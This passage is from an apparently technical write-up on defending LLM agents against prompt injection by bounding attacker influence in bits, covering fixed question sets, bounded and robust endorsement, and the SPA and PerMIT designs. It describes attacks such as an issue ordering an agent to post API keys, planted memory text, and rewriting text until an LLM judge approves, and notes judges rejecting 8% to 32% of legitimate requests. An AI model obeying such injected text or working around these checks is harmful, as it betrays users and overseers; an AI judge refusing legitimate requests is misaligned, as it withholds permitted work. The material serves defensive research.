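A fixed question set may even help an attacker reach the ceiling on their influence. If the questions are public, as they might be in an open-source project, the attacker doesn't have to guess them and can try different texts on the same model until one works.

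The developer gains more from knowing the questions and can, for example, easily list contradictions in advance. If the software rejects the 16 transcripts that an honest reader can't produce and reports them all with a single code, 25 outcomes remain and the ceiling falls to 4.64 bits.

A fixed form can need many more questions than an adaptive agent, as the example with 64 software versions showed. The developer can avoid the extra questions by writing the adaptive search into the form as branches. The branched form's 64 possible endings are just as easy to list.

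### Reviewing every transcript

Forty transcripts are few enough for a person to check. A developer might assign actions to them like this:

| Answers | Transcripts | Action |
|---|---|---|
| No request | 20 | Leave the issue alone |
| Request, bug report | 4 | Add the label "bug" |
| Request, feature request | 4 | Add the label "feature" |
| Request, documentation change | 4 | Run a spelling checker on the documentation and propose corrections |
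| Request, security issue or other | 8 | Pass the issue to a person |

The attacker can choose among five actions, which is 2.32 bits of influence. None of the actions publishes anything, so the order in Iskhakov's test issue to post API keys cannot take effect. The review also shows that the questions about specific files and urgency don't affect the action. Dropping them cuts the number of transcripts from 40 to 10 without changing what the system does.

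The work of reviewing every possible transcript grows quickly with the number of questions. If each transcript takes one minute, a reviewer can read 2,400 in a 40-hour week. That is enough for 11 yes/no questions, which have 2,048 possible transcripts. The limit falls to seven questions if each also allows "can't tell", and to four if each has five possible answers. Ten reviewers working for a week could cover 14 yes/no questions. Twenty yes/no questions have about a million possible transcripts, which would take one person more than eight years to review at 40 hours a week.

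A developer can still review a longer form if a few rules cover all the transcripts. A rule that passes an issue to a person whenever the answer to question seven is "yes" settles half of the million transcripts. The software could also count the "yes" answers and choose the action from the total, which has only 21 possible values. This works only if ordinary software applies the rules. A language model with the same rules in its instructions might not follow them for every transcript, so the developer would have to go back to testing.

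### Bounded endorsement

Software can also enforce a fixed list when a program begins to trust an answer. Garby and colleagues give the example of an agent that sorts an email into one of a few categories and uses the category as the subject of its reply. Their email tool accepts only trusted subjects, so the agent's program has to endorse the category. Bounded endorsement, the function described earlier, does this by checking the category against a fixed list of n values, and is meant to admit at most log₂ n bits.

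The function makes a trusted copy of the reader's value, then compares the copy with the list and releases it only if it matches an entry. The copy must be made before the check because LLMbda treats everything inside a branch as untrusted if untrusted data decided whether to take that branch, and an endorsement inside such a branch has no effect.

The list has to be written into the function or into the library that loads before the agent's program. If the program could supply a list at runtime, nobody would know n in advance. A model writing the program might pass a thousand payees where the developer expected two categories, and one endorsement would then admit almost 10 bits.

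A list built from untrusted text would be worse. If the program passed a list whose only item was the reader's own output, the output would always match, so any text could get through a check that is supposed to admit log₂ 1 = 0 bits. LLMbda's labels should prevent this, since a comparison with an untrusted item gives an untrusted result. A controller that doesn't track labels lacks this protection.

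Bounded endorsement works for yes/no verdicts and categories, but it would reject many endorsements the banking agent needs, such as those of account numbers and amounts. Garby and colleagues justify these endorsements by pointing to the user's request. A user who asks an agent to pay the bill in a file has decided to trust the file's contents, and a fixed list can't make that decision safer.

### Robust endorsement

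Bounded endorsement limits each answer separately, but one endorsement can lead to another. Suppose a program endorses a summary of a web page and gives the summary to a model that writes more code. The new code counts as trusted even though a stranger may have influenced it, so any endorsements inside it take full effect.

Garby and colleagues propose robust endorsement to block such chains. When the program endorses a value, that value and everything computed from it get an extra mark. The program stops if it tries to endorse anything that already has the mark. The parser also rejects any generated code that contains the ordinary endorsement instruction, so a model can't use that instruction to bypass the check.

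The mark spreads through decisions as well as data. Suppose a program asks the reader whether an issue is a bug report, endorses the answer, and asks a second question only if the answer was "yes". Under LLMbda's rules, everything in that branch has the mark, so the program stops when it tries to endorse the second answer. Robust endorsement therefore rules out adaptive questioning in which one endorsed answer determines whether the program endorses the next.

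The program can instead collect both answers while they are still untrusted, combine them, and endorse only the result. If the agent should act only when an issue is a bug report and names an existing file, software can reduce the two answers to one "yes" or "no". The attacker then has 1 bit of influence instead of the 2 bits that separate endorsements would allow.

Garby and colleagues expect robust endorsement to hardly limit what the banking agent can do, because its programs don't endorse values that come from earlier endorsements. They don't yet have a precise definition of what the restriction guarantees.

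### Plans written before any text is read

In *SPA*, a planner model fixes the questions for each user request. It writes a complete plan in a small language with six kinds of step: load a stored result, call a tool, question the reader, show something to the user, branch, and loop. The plan includes a schema for the answer to each question and both sides of every branch, because the planner never sees a result. If the plan fails a check or a step goes wrong, the request ends without a second attempt, so the planner gets no information from failures.

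An attacker can change the course of such a plan only through its branches and loops. Three conditions in a row allow at most eight routes through the plan, or 3 bits of influence, because each condition is either true or false even when it tests a long piece of text. Loops are harder to bound, since they run once per item and the attacker may control the number of items.

The routes don't limit what the answers contain. *SPA* lets the planner include free-text fields in a schema, and a later step can pass that text to a tool. Its information-flow control labels an answer as untrusted if it came from untrusted text, and does the same for any step in a branch that depends on that answer. A tool that requires trusted input can't use such an answer or run in such a branch. The design has no endorsement, so a "yes" from a stranger's email is as untrusted as the whole email.

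In *SPA*'s tests on the 97 AgentDojo tasks, the agent solved 53.0% of tasks with the label checks off, and four of 949 attack runs succeeded. With the checks on, no attack succeeded, but the agent solved only 29.0% of tasks. The checks stopped about 53% of all trials before the plan ran, usually because the plan passed a tool's untrusted output to a tool that needed trusted input.

The four successful attacks were all on the same banking task, which asks the agent to follow the instructions in a file. Fixing the plan in advance gives little protection when the plan is to follow those instructions. When Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on this task without its policy checks, the model wrote a loop that read the file and had an instruction for each tool. An attacker could then choose the tools through the file's text, and two attacks succeeded. With the eleven tools in the banking benchmark,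 an attacker would have 3.46 bits of choice on each pass through such a loop, not counting the choice of arguments.

Fixing the plan is usually enough to defeat an attack that needs a step the plan wouldn't normally contain. Garby and colleagues classified 97 of the benchmark's 144 pairs of tasks and attacks as this kind. In the other 47, the plan may already include the tool call that the attacker wants, such as a payment, and the attacker only has to influence the details.

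*SPA* also gives an idea of what an agent loses when it can't plan from earlier results. In one experiment, each task became a series of two to five requests, with a new plan for each request. The agent solved 65.9% of tasks when the planner could see the stored results of earlier requests, and 62.5% when it could see only descriptions of them. Showing the results raised the score on banking tasks from 56.2% to 81.3% but lowered it on travel tasks from 70% to 50%, though both groups are small. The experiment understates the value of adaptive questions because the user's later requests already guided the agent to the next step.

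### Replies from a fixed alphabet

*PerMIT* instead fixes the replies and leaves the agent free to choose its next step. Its privileged agent can search memory, store notes, call tools and revise its plan. It gets back one of a few replies: an acknowledgement, a failure code, a decision to accept or reject, the exact text of an already trusted item, or a handle. A handle is a reference number that the agent can pass to a tool but can't open.

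The agent learns nothing about untrusted memory from the handles, because their numbers depend only on its sequence of operations. A search returns the same handle whether it finds something, finds nothing or crashes. This closes several of the side channels described earlier, such as refusals and missing-information flags, but it also means the agent can't tell whether its search worked.

Untrusted text can influence the agent only at a confirmation gate, where a person or a model sees the exact text and decides whether the agent may use it with a particular tool. Each decision gives the agent at most 1 bit of information. But if the gate accepts the text, the agent may read all of it, and the text isn't restricted to a list of allowed values.

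*PerMIT* includes a computer-checked proof of this for a single user's memory. If two runs have the same user input, randomness and timing, and the gate displays and decides the same things in both, then the agent behaves identically, however much the hidden memory differs. The theorem does not quantify the attacker's influence, because the displayed text can be of any length.

The tests used Trojan Hippo, a benchmark in which an attacker plants text in an agent's memory that takes effect in a later session. With a gate that accepted every request, attacks succeeded 10% of the time against two models and never against two others. With no defence, one of these models followed the planted text 80% of the time in some memory setups. No attack succeeded when a language model judged the requests at the gate, but in a separate check on three of the models, the judges rejected 8% to 32% of legitimate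 requests.

A model that decides whether to allow a request is itself a quarantined reader, because it reads the attacker's text and answers one yes/no question. *PerMIT* leaves open how well such judges would resist an attacker who keeps rewriting the text until the judge approves a version.

### Issues that fit no question

A fixed set can only cover the kinds of issue its author expected. Jacob and colleagues' handoff, for example, describes bugs, but 65 of the 300 GitHub issues they started from in their tests were feature requests (by subtraction). A project that used only this handoff would have needed another way to handle those 65 issues.

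Adding "other" to an answer set costs very little by itself. What matters is what happens next. Suppose that in Iskhakov's dialogue, the answer "other" to the question about the type of request let the agent make up three more five-way questions. The number of transcripts would rise from 40 to

2 × (4 × 4 + 125 × 4) = 1,032,

and 1,000 of them would include questions that nobody had reviewed. It doesn't help that honest issues rarely lead there, because an attacker can make the reader answer "other" every time. If the reader could explain "other" in 50 characters of its own, the attacker would gain up to about 328 bits.

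"Other" is safe if it leads to a fixed action, such as passing the issue to a person. The developer can estimate how much work this will create by running the reader on old issues and counting how many end in "other". If one in ten did, a project with 50 new issues a day would send about five a day to a person.

The developer can reduce that number by adding questions for the most common gaps, but every new yes/no question doubles the number of transcripts. If each transcript takes a minute to review, going from 11 questions to 12 adds 34 hours. An attacker could also file many issues of one unusual kind to get a question that helps the attack added to the set. Any new question should therefore go through the same review as the original ones before the agent uses it.
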